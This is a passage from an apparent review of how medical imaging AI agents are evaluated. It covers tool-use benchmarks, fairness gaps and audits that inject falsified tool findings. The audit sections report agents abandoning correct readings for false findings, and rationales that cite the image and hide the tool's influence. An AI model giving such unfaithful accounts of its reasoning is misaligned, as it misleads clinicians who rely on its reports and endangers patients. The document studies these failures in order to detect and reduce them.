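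The same experiment shows how much MedRAX's answers vary even with the same film and tools. To build its procedures, EGSE compares successful and failed runs on the same question, and it skips any question that doesn't produce two of each within eight attempts. At least 296 of the 1,498 questions, or about a fifth, passed this filter, which means MedRAX got each of them right at least twice and wrong at least twice.

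Having radiologists judge finished reports is closer to clinical work than asking six-choice questions, but it also leaves the agent's intermediate steps hidden. In a blinded comparison described in *CXRAgent*, five radiologists judged reports on 100 samples for completeness, accuracy and clinical usefulness, with the image and a reference report in front of them. On average, they preferred CXRAgent's reports to those of four rivals, including MedRAX.

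### Choosing tools that never fail

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced the RadABench benchmark in *How Well Can Modern LLMs Act as Agent Cores in Radiology Environments?* and later updated it with newer models. GPT-4 wrote 2,200 fictional patient records, and a radiologist spent more than a month refining them. The benchmark has 24,200 questions covering eleven kinds of task, from outlining an organ to planning treatment. The agent reads a description of each available tool, plans a sequence of calls and receives simulated outputs. These outputs are always correct, so that any failure must come from the agent.

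The benchmark varies the set of tools. The basic set has twelve, just enough for every task. Other sets add irrelevant tools, up to a total of 169, or leave out one that the task requires. In another variation, several tools do the same job and the agent has to pick the one with the highest stated accuracy.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 69.1% of regular tasks, 50.9% of medium ones and 32.7% of the hardest. None of the five recent models tested did better on the hardest tasks. As the number of irrelevant tools rose from the lowest level to the highest, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy in matching the right tools fell from 81.5% to 61.7%, and the rate at which it completed the whole sequence fell from 85.6% to 42.5%. The larger drop in completion suggests that the difficulty lies more in carrying out the sequence than in choosing the tools. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models can usually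 draw up a plausible plan but then lose track of intermediate results or pass the wrong one to the next tool. When a necessary tool was missing, agents were better at detecting that the task was impossible than at identifying the missing tool.

These results measure the agent's planning and bookkeeping, but they can't show whether it would notice a bad output, because the simulated tools never produce one. The stated accuracies are also more helpful than those a hospital would have. Mia's developers could have honestly reported its performance on older mammography machines, and an agent in Grampian that trusted the figure would still have been misled.

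Zheng and colleagues also ran 165 real cases with working tools, 55 for each of three tasks. The best system diagnosed 47.6% of cases correctly. The figure would have been 57.7% if the agent had made every tool call correctly and the tools had matched their published accuracy. The size of this gap is uncertain because, with only 55 cases, chance could move the observed figure by about 13 points either way, and because the tools may not work as well on the test images as their developers reported.

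### One agent or several

Brain MRI tests agents on longer sequences of steps, because general language models can't analyse a three-dimensional scan directly. In *Agentic Large Language Models for Training-Free Neuro-Radiological Image Analysis*, Erdur, Scholz and colleagues (2026) gave agents 24 tools that run on local computers. The tools remove the skull from the image, align scans, outline tumours and measure them. The language model receives only text and file names.

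Erdur and colleagues compared three designs. In the first, a single agent has all the tools. The other two divide the work among specialist agents for preparing, segmenting and analysing scans. In the "agents-as-tools" design, the specialists send one another formatted requests and responses. In the "handoffs" design, one specialist passes control and the full history of the run to the next.

The team tried each design with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 255 cases from 105 patients. In one task, the agent had to report tumour volumes and locations from a single scan, and in another, changes between scans. In a third, it had to classify how a tumour had responded to treatment under the RANO criteria, standard rules that distinguish, for example, stable from progressive disease.

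| Model and design | Single scan (150 cases) | Change over time (75 cases) | Treatment response (30 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, single agent | 94.3% | 90.9% | 26 correct |
| GPT-5.4, handoffs | 95.6% | 92.5% | 26 correct |
| GPT-5.4, agents-as-tools | 92.2% | 88.9% | 23 correct |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, single agent | 95.6% | 92.4% | 24 correct |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, handoffs | 96.5% | 91.4% | 23 correct |
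| Gemini 3.1 Pro, agents-as-tools | 85.8% | 81.2% | 21 correct |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, single agent | 97.7% | 88.6% | 25 correct |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, handoffs | 98.4% | 90.7% | 26 correct |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, agents-as-tools | 93.2% | 85.9% | 22 correct |

Thirty cases are too few to rank the designs on treatment response. The best and worst results differ by only five patients. Even if the better system was right on those five and the two agreed on all the others, chance alone would produce a 5–0 split, in one direction or the other, one time in sixteen. The differences within each model are even smaller.

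The first two tasks give firmer evidence that agents-as-tools did worse. It scored between 3.4 and 10.7 points below handoffs with every model on both tasks. The trajectories show that this was partly because its agents repeated steps such as skull removal on scans that didn't need them, which altered the images and made the tumour outlines less accurate. With Gemini, this design also repeatedly chose the wrong segmenter. Handoffs and the single agent differed by about two points at most, and with Gemini the single agent was ahead on the second task. These differences are too small to show which of the two is better, particularly as many of the questions concern the same patients.

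Erdur and colleagues also compared the tools that each agent called with a list of those it should have called. Precision is the share of the agent's calls that were on the list, and recall is the share of the list that the agent called. The order doesn't count, because several orders can be valid. GPT-5.4 with handoffs scored perfectly on both measures in 64 runs, but 17 of those runs still had at least one error in the final answer, which a check of the tool calls alone would have missed. Erdur and colleagues take these errors as a sign that the tools themselves limit the accuracy of the output.

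The scores may not carry over to a new hospital. The tumour segmenters are past winners of BraTS, a series of public competitions, and some of the test scans come from a BraTS collection, so the segmenters may have trained on similar or identical images. Erdur and colleagues included 12 unprocessed cases from their own hospital in Munich, but these are too few to estimate performance there separately.

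### Where gaps between patient groups arise

When an agent does worse for one group of patients, the final score doesn't show which part of the run is responsible. Xu, Jin and Li (2026), in *DUCX*, looked for the source in MedRAX's trajectories. They ran the agent with five language models on ChestAgentBench and on 2,000 new questions about MIMIC-CXR films, and compared men with women and patients under 60 with older ones. They measured gaps at four stages:

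- End to end, the gap is the difference in final accuracy between two groups.
- For tool exposure, they compare accuracy only in runs that used a given tool at least once.
- For tool transition, they compare how often one tool follows another. If the segmenter follows 30% of classifier calls for women and 20% for men, the gap is 10 points.
- For reasoning, they compare the final text on a quality score from another language model, the number of hedging words such as "possibly", and mentions of age or sex.

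The end-to-end gaps in accuracy were small. With Qwen3-VL-8B on ChestAgentBench, the gap between men and women was 3.2 points, with a confidence interval from 0.2 to 7.1. This interval doesn't rule out a gap of zero, because Xu and colleagues measured the size of the gap and ignored its direction. The result can't be negative, so an agent with no real bias would also show a small positive gap by chance. They also report a gap of 20.8 points between age groups on equalised odds, which compares the groups' error rates, with a very wide interval from 8.9 to 33.7.

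The gaps were larger when runs were grouped by the tool they used. In runs that used the segmenter, the difference in accuracy between men and women reached 50 points, while the gaps for the classifier and the phrase locator stayed near zero. But a 50-point gap could come from a single wrong answer if the agent called the segmenter for only two men and two women. The agent may also call the segmenter for different kinds of question in each group. This is plausible because, on the MIMIC-CXR questions, the largest gaps came with a tool that merely displays images. The segmenter result is a good reason to inspect those runs, but it doesn't prove that the segmenter works worse for one sex.

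The sequence of tools differed more between male and female patients than between age groups. On the MIMIC-CXR questions, for example, the agent returned to the classifier after displaying an image more often for male patients. The difference in hedging between the sexes depended heavily on the language model. On ChestAgentBench, it averaged 5.3 hedging words per answer for Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with about 0.1 or less for three of the other models.

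The overall scores also raise the possibility that the wording of ChestAgentBench's questions gives answers away. MedRAX scored 69.1% on them with Qwen3-8B, which reads only text, and 67.3% with Qwen3-VL-8B, which can also take images. On the MIMIC-CXR questions, it scored 49.9% with Qwen3-8B and 54.8% with Qwen3-VL-8B. These scores don't prove that the wording gives answers away, because the text-only model still gets information about the film from the tools. Running the questions without any image or tools would test this more directly.

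Testers could use the same method with hospitals or scanners instead of patient groups, but they would need a benchmark that records where each film came from.

### A right answer from a wrong outline

In one published case, MedRAX had to determine which disease predominated and which lung it affected more. It used the report generator to identify the disease and the segmenter to compare the lungs, and it correctly chose left pneumothorax, in which air between the left lung and the chest wall lets the lung collapse. In an invented run on a similar question, the segmenter makes a mistake.

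The right lung covers 50,000 pixels and the partly collapsed left lung 30,000. The report generator correctly drafts "left pneumothorax". The film comes from a portable machine unlike any in the segmenter's training data, and the segmenter misses the lower half of the left lung, returning an area of 15,000 pixels. The agent calculates that the left lung is 30% the size of the right, when the true figure is 60%. The left lung is smaller by either figure, so the agent picks the correct option.

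A tester can compare the outline with a radiologist's using the Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. A perfect match scores 1, and this outline scores 2 × 15,000 / (15,000 + 30,000) = 0.67.

| Method | What the tester compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-level | The chosen option with the answer key | Correct, full marks |
| Step-level, tool calls only | The tools called with the tools expected | Precision 1.0, recall 1.0 |
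| Step-level, tool outputs | The left-lung outline with a radiologist's | Dice 0.67, a fail if the tester requires 0.90 |

Checking the form of the output wouldn't expose the error either. *NeuroAgent* (Zhong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that prepares brain scans for research and accepts a step only when the output files have the required structure. An outline of half a lung would pass such a check if it were saved in the correct format. The evaluation also graded the processing steps. Capable models identified what the user wanted up to 100% of the time, but the best one got only 84.8% of the steps right. A language model used as a grader, as in Li and colleagues' tests, might also approve the bad outline, since the measurement supports the correct answer.

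Grading tool outputs takes far more work than checking answer letters. A radiologist has to outline the lungs on every test film, and the grader has to accept different valid sequences of tool calls. Here, an agent that relied only on the report generator would also have been right, so penalising it for not calling the segmenter would be unfair.

The error in the outline could still do harm later in the same conversation. If the doctor asked how far the left lung had collapsed, MedRAX could reuse the outline in its memory and report a lung half its true size. The same error could also change the answer for another patient. Suppose the right lung has collapsed to 30,000 pixels and the left is healthy at 50,000. If the segmenter again misses half of the left lung, it returns 25,000 pixels, and the healthy lung appears smaller than the collapsed one. The report generator identifies the right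 lung as collapsed, but the measurements suggest the left, so the agent has to choose between the two results.

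## An audit that fed agents false findings

Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, measured how often agents give up a correct reading of an image when a tool's output contradicts it. Each agent answered a question about a radiology image, received a false finding and answered again. The preprint reports a pilot from August 2026 with only 20 cases, but unlike the benchmarks above, it directly tests whether an agent keeps a correct answer when a tool is wrong.

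### Two answers per case

The cases come from VQA-RAD, a public collection of radiology images with questions from clinicians. Roy and colleagues drew 20 yes-or-no questions at random from the 251 in its test set whose answers they could reverse.

The agent first sees the image and the question, with no tool for analysing the image. It submits an answer, a confidence level and a one-sentence rationale. The program then repeats that answer word for word and introduces one false claim that negates the truth, such as that there is no fracture when the film shows one. The agent answers again. Nobody warns it that the claim may be false or asks whether it noticed a conflict, since either would prompt it to look for one.

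The audit presents the same claim in one of two ways. In the tool condition, the agent may call an image-analysis tool, which returns the claim as structured data. In the prose condition, the claim appears in the conversation as a sentence attributed to a radiologist.

A commission error means giving up a correct judgement because an automated cue was wrong. The audit's main measure is the commission-error rate:

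P(second answer wrong | first answer correct, claim false)

This rate is the share of initially correct answers that the agent changes to wrong ones after the false claim. Claude Haiku 4.5 first answered 18 questions correctly and then switched to wrong answers on 15 of them, so its rate was 15/18, or 83.3%.

Cases that the agent first got wrong don't count, because a second wrong answer doesn't show that the false claim influenced it. An agent that got 8 of 20 questions wrong and ignored every tool would still give 40% wrong answers, and a simple error count would make it look easily misled. Researchers who study people use the same restriction. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on automation bias in pathology, cites a review that proposed measuring the bias by how often wrong system output overturns an initially correct judgement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation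 bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount contradictory information. Radiologists show it too. The drawback of the restriction is that only 13 to 18 cases per model remain in this audit.

### Results for four models

Roy and colleagues tested four Claude models from the company Anthropic.

| Model | First answer correct | Then wrong after the false tool output | Then wrong after the same claim in a radiologist's name |
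|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 15 (83.3%) | 16 (88.9%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 6 (42.9%) | 12 (85.7%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 3 (20.0%) | 13 (86.7%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 1 (7.7%) | 10 (76.9%) |

No model accepted a false finding from the tool but rejected it in prose on the same case. Opus 5 accepted the finding only in prose in nine cases, and Sonnet 5 did so in ten. If the two formats were equally persuasive, a 9–0 split in either direction would occur by chance once in 256 times. The differences for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 remain significant after correcting for testing four models, but the difference for Sonnet 4.6 does not. The percentages are much less certain, with margins of roughly 20 points either way.

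The tool column overstates Sonnet 5's resistance to false findings. An agent saw the false output only if it called the tool, which Sonnet 5 did in just 8 of its 15 cases. The other seven were still counted as resistance. Sonnet 5 made errors in three of the eight cases where it called the tool, or 37.5%. Counting only such cases, the error rates for Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 5 were 88.2%, 46.2% and 7.7%. The models stay in the same order, but Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 are closer together.

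Skill at reading images doesn't explain the order. Without tools, Haiku 4.5 had the highest accuracy (90.0%) and Opus 5 the lowest (72.2%), although with so few cases the gap could be due to chance. The models also ran with different settings for how much they could reason before answering, because no single setting in the company's interface worked for all four.

The most dangerous claim is one that denies a real finding, because a patient may then go untreated. The models were no less likely to err on these claims than on others. Their commission-error rates under the false tool were 87.5%, 50.0%, 16.7% and 16.7%, in the order of the table. Opus 5's only error under the tool was on a claim that denied a real finding.

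### False results from search, summaries and code

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, gives some idea of how far these results apply beyond one company's models. It tested 14 general models with three tools: a web search, a second language model that summarises documents, and a program that runs calculations. The team changed only the part of each tool's output that mattered for the answer. For example, search results might name a former German chancellor as the current one, or the program might return a number with the wrong size or sign.

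The adoption rate is how often false content in a tool's output reached the final answer. The override rate is the adoption rate on questions that the model usually answered correctly without the tool. The override rate resembles the commission-error rate, but Yang and colleagues tested the model without the tool in separate runs, so the model had not already given an answer when it received the false content.

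| Tool | Override rate (14 models) | Adoption from the tool (6 models) | Adoption when the user supplied the content (6 models) | Adoption from the tool with an instruction to verify (6 models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 56.4% | 75.4% | 77.4% | 70.0% |
| Document summaries | 26.8% | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.2% |
| Calculations | 33.5% | 40.2% | 1.8% | 30.4% |

Larger models have the problem too. On 90 search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 had override rates between 33.3% and 40.0%.

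In one test, seven models answered multiple-choice questions about long texts, relying on a report from a second model that had the full text. This put them in much the same position as an imaging agent whose language model never receives the X-ray. A single false sentence in the report overrode 91.9% of the answers that the models had got right without it. In another test, six models had to look up a fact with one tool and use it in a calculation with another. Their accuracy fell from over 98% to between 20% and 26% when both tools returned false results.

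### Why the radiologist's sentence carried more weight

The audit doesn't establish that the Claude models trust radiologists more than software, because it changed the delivery along with the source. The agent requested the tool's claim and received it as data, whereas the radiologist's claim arrived unrequested as ordinary prose. Roy and colleagues point out that the models may discount tool output in general, regardless of the source it names. Or the models may treat the prose as the user's own opinion and agree with it, which is called sycophancy.

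Yang and colleagues found the opposite pattern for calculations. Models adopted 40.2% of false results when the tool returned them but only 1.8% when the user stated the same numbers. The source made little difference for search results and summaries. The models also had no tool when the user supplied the content, so the conditions differed in more than the source. Together, the two studies don't support a general rule that language models are more likely to accept false information from people than from tools, or the reverse.

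Two further tests would separate the explanations. One would present a machine's claim as prose, and the other would deliver a radiologist's claim through a tool. The second matters in practice because an agent that can search records receives radiologists' old reports this way. Until someone runs it, a test that falsifies only classifier outputs may overstate how well an agent resists errors, as Roy and colleagues warn.

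### Resisting a tool or ignoring it

Roy and colleagues ran the tool with correct findings and with false ones. Opus 5 gave the same answer both times in 16 of 18 cases, while Haiku 4.5 did so in only 4 of 20. Opus 5 made one commission error in 13 cases with the false tool, but this may not reflect good judgement, since its answers rarely changed with the tool's findings.

The tool made almost no difference to Opus 5's score, whether the tool's answers were right or wrong. Opus 5 answered 13 of its 18 questions correctly without the tool and 12 with the false tool. Only two of its answers differed between the false tool and the correct one, so it got at most 14 right with the correct tool. It therefore got at least four wrong even though the correct tool gave it the right answer every time.

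Haiku 4.5, by contrast, got 18 of 20 right on its own, so a correct tool could add at most two right answers, while the false tool reduced its score by 15. If the tool is right in a share r of cases and its errors fall at random, the gain is at most 2r and the loss is 15(1 − r). Haiku 4.5 would benefit only if r exceeded 15/17, or about 88%. A tool could exceed this threshold at one hospital and fall below it at another, where the agent would do better without it.

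An agent that ignores its tools would get a perfect score in a test that uses only false outputs. Testers therefore also need to run the same cases with correct outputs and check that the agent's answers improve.

Ignoring good tools can also do harm. *MEISSA* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes Meissa, a small medical agent that runs offline. In one case, it made six tool calls about an 18-year-old's chest X-rays, and none found anything abnormal. Meissa still described a thickened, irregular airway that wasn't there and chose the wrong answer.

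Studies disagree on whether stronger models use tools with better judgement. In *When Tools Lie* (2026), corrupted tool feedback lowered a Claude Haiku model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 100% to 72.4% and a Claude Sonnet model's from 100% to 81.5%. The weaker model lost more, as in the imaging audit. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) reports the reverse for a tool that classifies items in a network, such as linked scientific papers. Stronger language models adopted the tool's output more completely, even when they could have found a better answer themselves. A hospital therefore can't assume that upgrading the language model will make an agent more careful with its tools.

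### What the rationales disclose

The agents' rationales for commission errors rarely mentioned a disagreement with the claim, so a radiologist reading one would probably not see that a tool had changed the agent's answer. Roy and colleagues had a language model check every second-phase rationale for any mention of a disagreement, and they grouped the commission errors by model and condition. In ten of the eleven groups, no rationale mentioned one, and in the remaining group 2 of 13 did.

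The rationales usually cited the image instead. In one case, Opus 5 first wrote that both halves of the diaphragm had a normal dome shape, with no flattening to suggest over-inflated lungs. After the false claim, it agreed with the radiologist and reported "loss of the normal diaphragmatic dome contour" on the same film. Haiku 4.5 did not mention the tool in 40% of its rationales for commission errors under the false tool. No person checked the language model's labels, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The diaphragm example still shows how a rationale can mislead, because anyone who saw only the second one would take it for a confident, independent reading.

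Yang and colleagues found that models rarely warned the user when they adopted false search or calculation results. Warnings appeared in 4.2% of these answers, and in 1.5% when the team left out Muse-Glimmer-30B, the one model that warned often. The team also looked at the reasoning that models produce before their final answer. When two Qwen models adopted a false calculation, their reasoning mentioned a problem in 87.9% and 96.0% of runs and included the correct value in 73.0% and 64.2%.

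Two small GPT models mentioned a problem in only 4.1% and 13.8% of such runs, but their developer releases summaries of their reasoning, not the full text. Remarks about formatting or rounding also counted as mentioning a problem. Reading a model's reasoning may therefore expose some tool failures, but how many depends on the model and on what its developer discloses.

Models' internal activations appear to differ between correct and corrupted results. For three models, Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations recorded just after a calculation came back, and it separated the two with an AUROC of at least 0.99. When the team altered the activations to make the models more sceptical, adoption generally fell but accuracy improved little, and the strongest setting reduced accuracy even with correct results.

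The more dependable audit method is to record the agent's answer before it sees any tool output and compare it with the final answer. A trajectory that starts with a tool call doesn't include that initial answer.

### Telling the agent to verify

Roy and colleagues repeated the false-tool test with an added instruction to verify automated findings against the image. The commission-error rate fell from 83.3% to 50.0% for Haiku 4.5, from 42.9% to 21.4% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 20.0% to zero for Sonnet 5. It stayed at 7.7% for Opus 5. None of the reductions was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The rationales for the remaining errors were as uninformative as before, since all of them cited the image and none mentioned a conflict.

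The audit didn't test the instruction with a correct tool, so it can't show whether agents got better at recognizing false findings or just rejected more findings overall. Yang and colleagues tested for this. Telling models to make further tool calls when results conflicted reduced adoption of false results by 4 to 10 points without lowering accuracy when the tools were right. A stricter instruction to compare results with the model's own knowledge cut adoption of false summaries from 39.0% to 29.3%, but it also lowered accuracy with correct summaries from 68.1% to 63.7%.

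Labelling search results as having low reliability reduced the average adoption of false results from 75.4% to 70.3%. Additional training on search questions had small or inconsistent effects. Since agents still adopted most of the false search results, a hospital shouldn't rely on a prompt or a label as its only safeguard.

### Errors that nobody injected

Agents also accept false outputs from real tools. Chen and colleagues show Meissa a microscope image of fungus and ask whether gastrointestinal tissue is present. Meissa prompts a segmenter to outline "gastrointestinal tissue", and the segmenter marks an area of 121,312 pixels. Meissa treats the area's size as confirmation and answers yes, although the image contains no such tissue. In a similar case, Meissa reports free air because the segmenter marked 5,192 pixels.

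The segmenter tends to outline something whatever it is asked to find, so an outline is weak evidence that the structure exists. Chen and colleagues describe these cases as tool errors overriding correct visual judgement. They may be right, but they don't report any answer Meissa gave before the tool call, so the cases don't meet the audit's definition of a commission error.

A chest X-ray case had a similar cause. One tool found no tension pneumothorax (trapped air that compresses the lung and heart), and the report generator described fluid and partial collapse. A third tool, built to locate any phrase it receives, drew a box for "tension pneumothorax". Meissa relied on the box, but the patient had a tumour.

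The order of the steps can also mislead an agent. *MedOpenClaw and MedFlowBench* (2026) describes a lung scan in which an agent outlined a lesion almost correctly, then discarded the outline. It later picked a wrong point manually and had the segmenter outline the area around it. The new outline seemed to confirm the choice, but only because the agent had used that point to direct the segmenter.

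Visible failures are easier to handle. Meissa still reached the right answer in 10 of 14 recoverable cases where a tool crashed or returned nonsense. But using tools on every question lowered its accuracy on ChestAgentBench from 54.2% without tools to 45.9%, while choosing when to call them raised it to 62.8%. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop partly to misleading outputs and partly to the extra text the model had to process.

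### How a new scanner's errors differ

Injecting errors gives testers control. Roy and colleagues knew that every claim was false, and the image stayed the same, so the inputs for the two answers must have differed only in the claim. However, a new scanner produces different kinds of errors from the ones they injected.

The errors a scanner change causes are often partial. It might move a score from 0.25 to 0.38 or a cardiothoracic ratio from 0.48 to 0.52, whereas a negated finding contradicts the truth outright. Agents may find partial errors harder to reject. In Yang and colleagues' calculation test, false results overrode 50.9% of correct answers when their sign was correct and 15.5% when it was wrong. Nobody has made the same comparison with imaging tools.

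Scanner errors can also affect several tools at once. *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026) tested language models on computer network traffic with some of their tools corrupted. When the models followed a corrupted result, 95% of their rationales cited the number of tools that agreed. An imaging agent that relied on agreement in this way would be most confident when one poor image had caused every tool to make the same error.

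The audit differed from a scanner change mainly in that it left the image intact, so an agent that checked the claim against the image had good evidence. After a scanner change, an answering model that receives the image works from the same altered image as the tool.

Suppose a tool is wrong about 150 of 1,000 patients after a scanner change, and the agent has a commission-error rate of 20%, meaning it abandons 20% of its correct answers when the tool's findings are false. If the agent can still read the images well, it might be right about 120 of the 150 on its own. It would then abandon 24 correct answers and, with the 30 it had wrong from the start, be wrong about 54 patients. If the agent reads the new images poorly, it might be right about only 30 on its own. It would then make only six commission errors but be wrong about 126 of the 150. Because the commission-error rate is 20% in both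 cases, testers also need to measure the agent's unaided accuracy on images from the new scanner.

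## Checking tool outputs before the answering model sees them

In Roy and colleagues' audit, models told to verify tool findings still accepted many false ones. A model can follow such an instruction only after it has read the false finding. In *Not All Evidence Is Admissible*, Zhang, Catalano and colleagues (2026) try to stop wrong outputs earlier by having a separate model screen each tool output before the answering model sees it. They call it evidence hijacking when a wrong tool output overrides a judgement the answering model would otherwise have got right. This is close to the audit's commission error, but the wrong outputs are real mistakes by working tools, not injected false findings. The work is a preprint and uses public datasets.

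### From tool output to admitted card

The main test concerns glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. In a photograph of the back of the eye, the end of the nerve appears as a disc with a paler cup at its centre. Doctors divide the cup's height by the disc's height, and a ratio above 0.7 goes with a higher risk of glaucoma (Fang, Li and colleagues, *REFUGE2 Challenge*, 2022).

Three segmenters outline the cup and disc in each photograph. Each segmenter has a tool agent that writes the result on a card, showing the outline drawn over the photograph and the cup-to-disc ratio calculated from it. The outline matters because a ratio of 0.75 alone doesn't show whether the segmenter was right.

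Another model, the checker, reads the photograph and all three cards and selects which cards to pass to the answering model. It checks whether each outline fits the photograph and whether the cards agree. It uses disagreements to find what to examine, but it is supposed to base its decision on the photograph, since tools can make the same mistake.

The answering model then receives the photograph and the admitted cards. It answers eight times, and the majority answer is final. If the checker admits no cards, the answering model uses the photograph alone.

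Suppose an eye has a true cup-to-disc ratio of 0.45. Two segmenters return 0.44 and 0.48, but the third traces the edge of the disc as the edge of the cup and returns 0.85. If the checker detects the misplaced outline, it removes the third output before the answering model receives it.

Some other agents check evidence against a conclusion they have already begun to form. The verifier in *MedTRACE* (2026) rates each tool output by whether it supports or contradicts the diagnoses under consideration. *Evidence-Based Actor-Verifier Reasoning for Echocardiographic Agents* (2026) describes a heart ultrasound agent that answers first and then has a verifier judge whether the evidence supports the answer. In either design, a bad output may already have shaped the conclusion. Zhang and colleagues' checker isn't given the answering model's reasoning, so it can't rate cards higher for agreeing with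 that reasoning. It also judges each output separately, whereas they argue that the trust an agent learns in training applies to a tool as a whole.

### How a card can make a model worse

A segmenter calculates its outline from the photograph, so the outline adds no information about the patient. A reader with unlimited skill would do equally well with or without it. A real model has limited skill, and a correct outline can help it by making the cup easier to measure. Usable information is how much of the information in an input a particular model can extract.

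*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) shows that extra input can't make a model's predictions worse on average if the model is free to disregard it, a condition called optional ignorance. Zhang and colleagues argue that a language model with fixed weights doesn't meet this condition, because whatever enters its context affects its answer.

They measure the effect of a set of cards A on one case with a formula that follows *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021):

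v(A) = log q(y|x,A) − log q(y|x)

Here x is the photograph and y is the correct diagnosis. The first q is the probability that the answering model gives to y when it has the cards, and the second is the probability it gives without them. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose the model gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.40 from the photograph alone and 0.80 after reading a good card, so v = log 0.80 − log 0.40 = 0.69. On another photograph, a bad card lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.20, so v = log 0.20 − log 0.80 = −1.39. The average over the two photographs is −0.35, so by this measure the model would have done better without the cards.

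A single photograph can have a negative value even if the model is able to ignore its input. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that values for single cases can be negative even though the average, under the original theory, can't. The model can also answer correctly when the value is negative. If a card lowers the probability of the correct diagnosis from 0.95 to 0.60, v is −0.46, but the model still favours that diagnosis.

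The claim that language models can't ignore what they read is too strong as a general rule. In Roy and colleagues' audit, Claude Opus 5 rarely changed its answer when the tool's finding changed. Zhang and colleagues' evidence for the claim comes from one much smaller model.

A checker outside the answering model restores the option of ignoring a card. The best possible checker would never do worse than showing every card or showing none, because it could always choose either. A real checker has no such guarantee, because it may reject the wrong cards. It also can't calculate v for a new patient, because the formula requires the correct diagnosis.

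### Fewer cards or better cards

A filter changes both which cards the answering model sees and how many. If most of the cards are wrong, discarding some at random may already help, so an improvement over showing every card wouldn't prove that the checker chooses well. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compare the checker with a random filter that admits as many cards for each image as the checker does. Any remaining advantage must come from the checker's choice of cards.

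Suppose a photograph has three cards, with v values of 0.7, −0.2 and −1.4 nats when the model sees each card alone. A filter that admits one card at random gets −0.3 nats on average. A checker that admits the best card gets 0.7, which is 1.0 nat more than the random filter.

In general, this advantage is approximately E[K × Cov(a, v)], where E is the average over cases, K is the number of cards, and a is 1 for an admitted card and 0 for a rejected one. The covariance is positive when the filter tends to admit the cards with higher v. In the example, K is 3 and the covariance is 1/3, which gives the same 1.0. The formula is exact when a filter admits one card, all of them or none. Otherwise, it ignores how admitted cards affect one another. Zhang and colleagues tested it on the glaucoma photographs with 483 filters, made by varying admission thresholds and adding noise to checkers' scores.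 The rank correlation between the predicted and measured advantages was 0.86.

### Results with and without the checker

The glaucoma test used the 400 photographs in REFUGE2's validation set, all from the Zhongshan Ophthalmic Center in China. According to *2nd Retinal Fundus Glaucoma Challenge*, which sets out the collection's design, doctors based the diagnoses on follow-up photographs, eye pressure, further scans and visual field tests. The reference answers therefore don't depend on anyone's reading of a single photograph.

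Zhang and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-8B, a freely available model with eight billion parameters, as both the checker and the answering model, without training it further. They kept the cards, the answering model and the eight-answer vote the same and changed only which cards the answering model saw. The table gives balanced accuracy for this test and for a second one on chest X-rays.

| Cards shown to the answering model | Glaucoma (400 images) | Chest X-ray (431 images) |
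|---|---|---|
| None | 0.636 | 0.676 |
| All | 0.627 | 0.821 |
| Random cards, as many as the checker admitted | 0.637 | 0.803 |
| Only the cards the checker rejected | 0.659 | 0.579 |
| Only the cards the checker admitted | 0.730 | 0.837 |

On glaucoma, the checker raised balanced accuracy by 0.103, to 0.730, compared with showing all the cards. Removing cards at random raised it by only 0.010, so the other 0.093 came from which cards the checker removed. This is good evidence that the checker could tell useful cards from misleading ones. Its accuracy was still modest, with an average error rate of 27% across the two groups.

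Zhang and colleagues count a card as wrong if its ratio differs from the true one by more than 0.10. The checker admitted 87% of the correct cards and 19% of the wrong ones in eyes with glaucoma, and 76% and 22% in eyes without it. When the checker saw only the cards, without the separate photograph, it admitted 27% of the wrong ones in eyes with glaucoma and 31% in eyes without it. It could still do fairly well because each card shows the outline on top of the photograph, which is part of the evidence.

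The checker still admits about one wrong card in five. If all three cards for an eye without glaucoma are wrong and the checker judges each independently, the chance that it admits at least one is 1 − 0.78³, or 53%. The chance is lower if the checker tends to admit or reject the cards together. Some errors that matter also fall within the 0.10 cut-off. If the true ratio is 0.66 and a card gives 0.74, the card counts as correct even though the two values are on opposite sides of the 0.7 line.

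The checker also rejected some good cards, which may be why using only the rejected cards gave a slightly better glaucoma score than using no cards. About four glaucoma photographs could account for that difference.

Accuracy fell as the number of wrong cards rose. When every card was shown, ordinary accuracy was 83% with all three correct, 61% with one wrong, and below 50% with two or three wrong. The model always received three cards, so input length can't explain the decline. Photographs on which the segmenters fail may also be harder to read, but with the checker, accuracy in every group stayed within seven points of the no-card result.

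### What 178 lost answers imply

Showing the answering model all the cards changed its answer from right to wrong on 178 of the 400 photographs (44.5%). Balanced accuracy fell only from 0.636 to 0.627 because the cards also corrected some wrong answers, and because balanced accuracy gives some photographs more weight than others.

According to Fang and colleagues, 80 of the photographs show eyes with glaucoma and 320 show eyes without it. Balanced accuracy gives the two groups equal weight, so one glaucoma photograph counts as much as four of the others. If a correct answer earns four points on a glaucoma photograph and one point on any other, a perfect score is 640. A balanced accuracy of 0.636 is 407 points, and 0.627 is 401.

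If all 178 lost answers concerned eyes without glaucoma, they lowered the total by 178 points. The total fell by only six, so the cards must have added 172 points elsewhere. Glaucoma photographs are worth four points each, so the model must have got at least 43 of them right with the cards and wrong without them.

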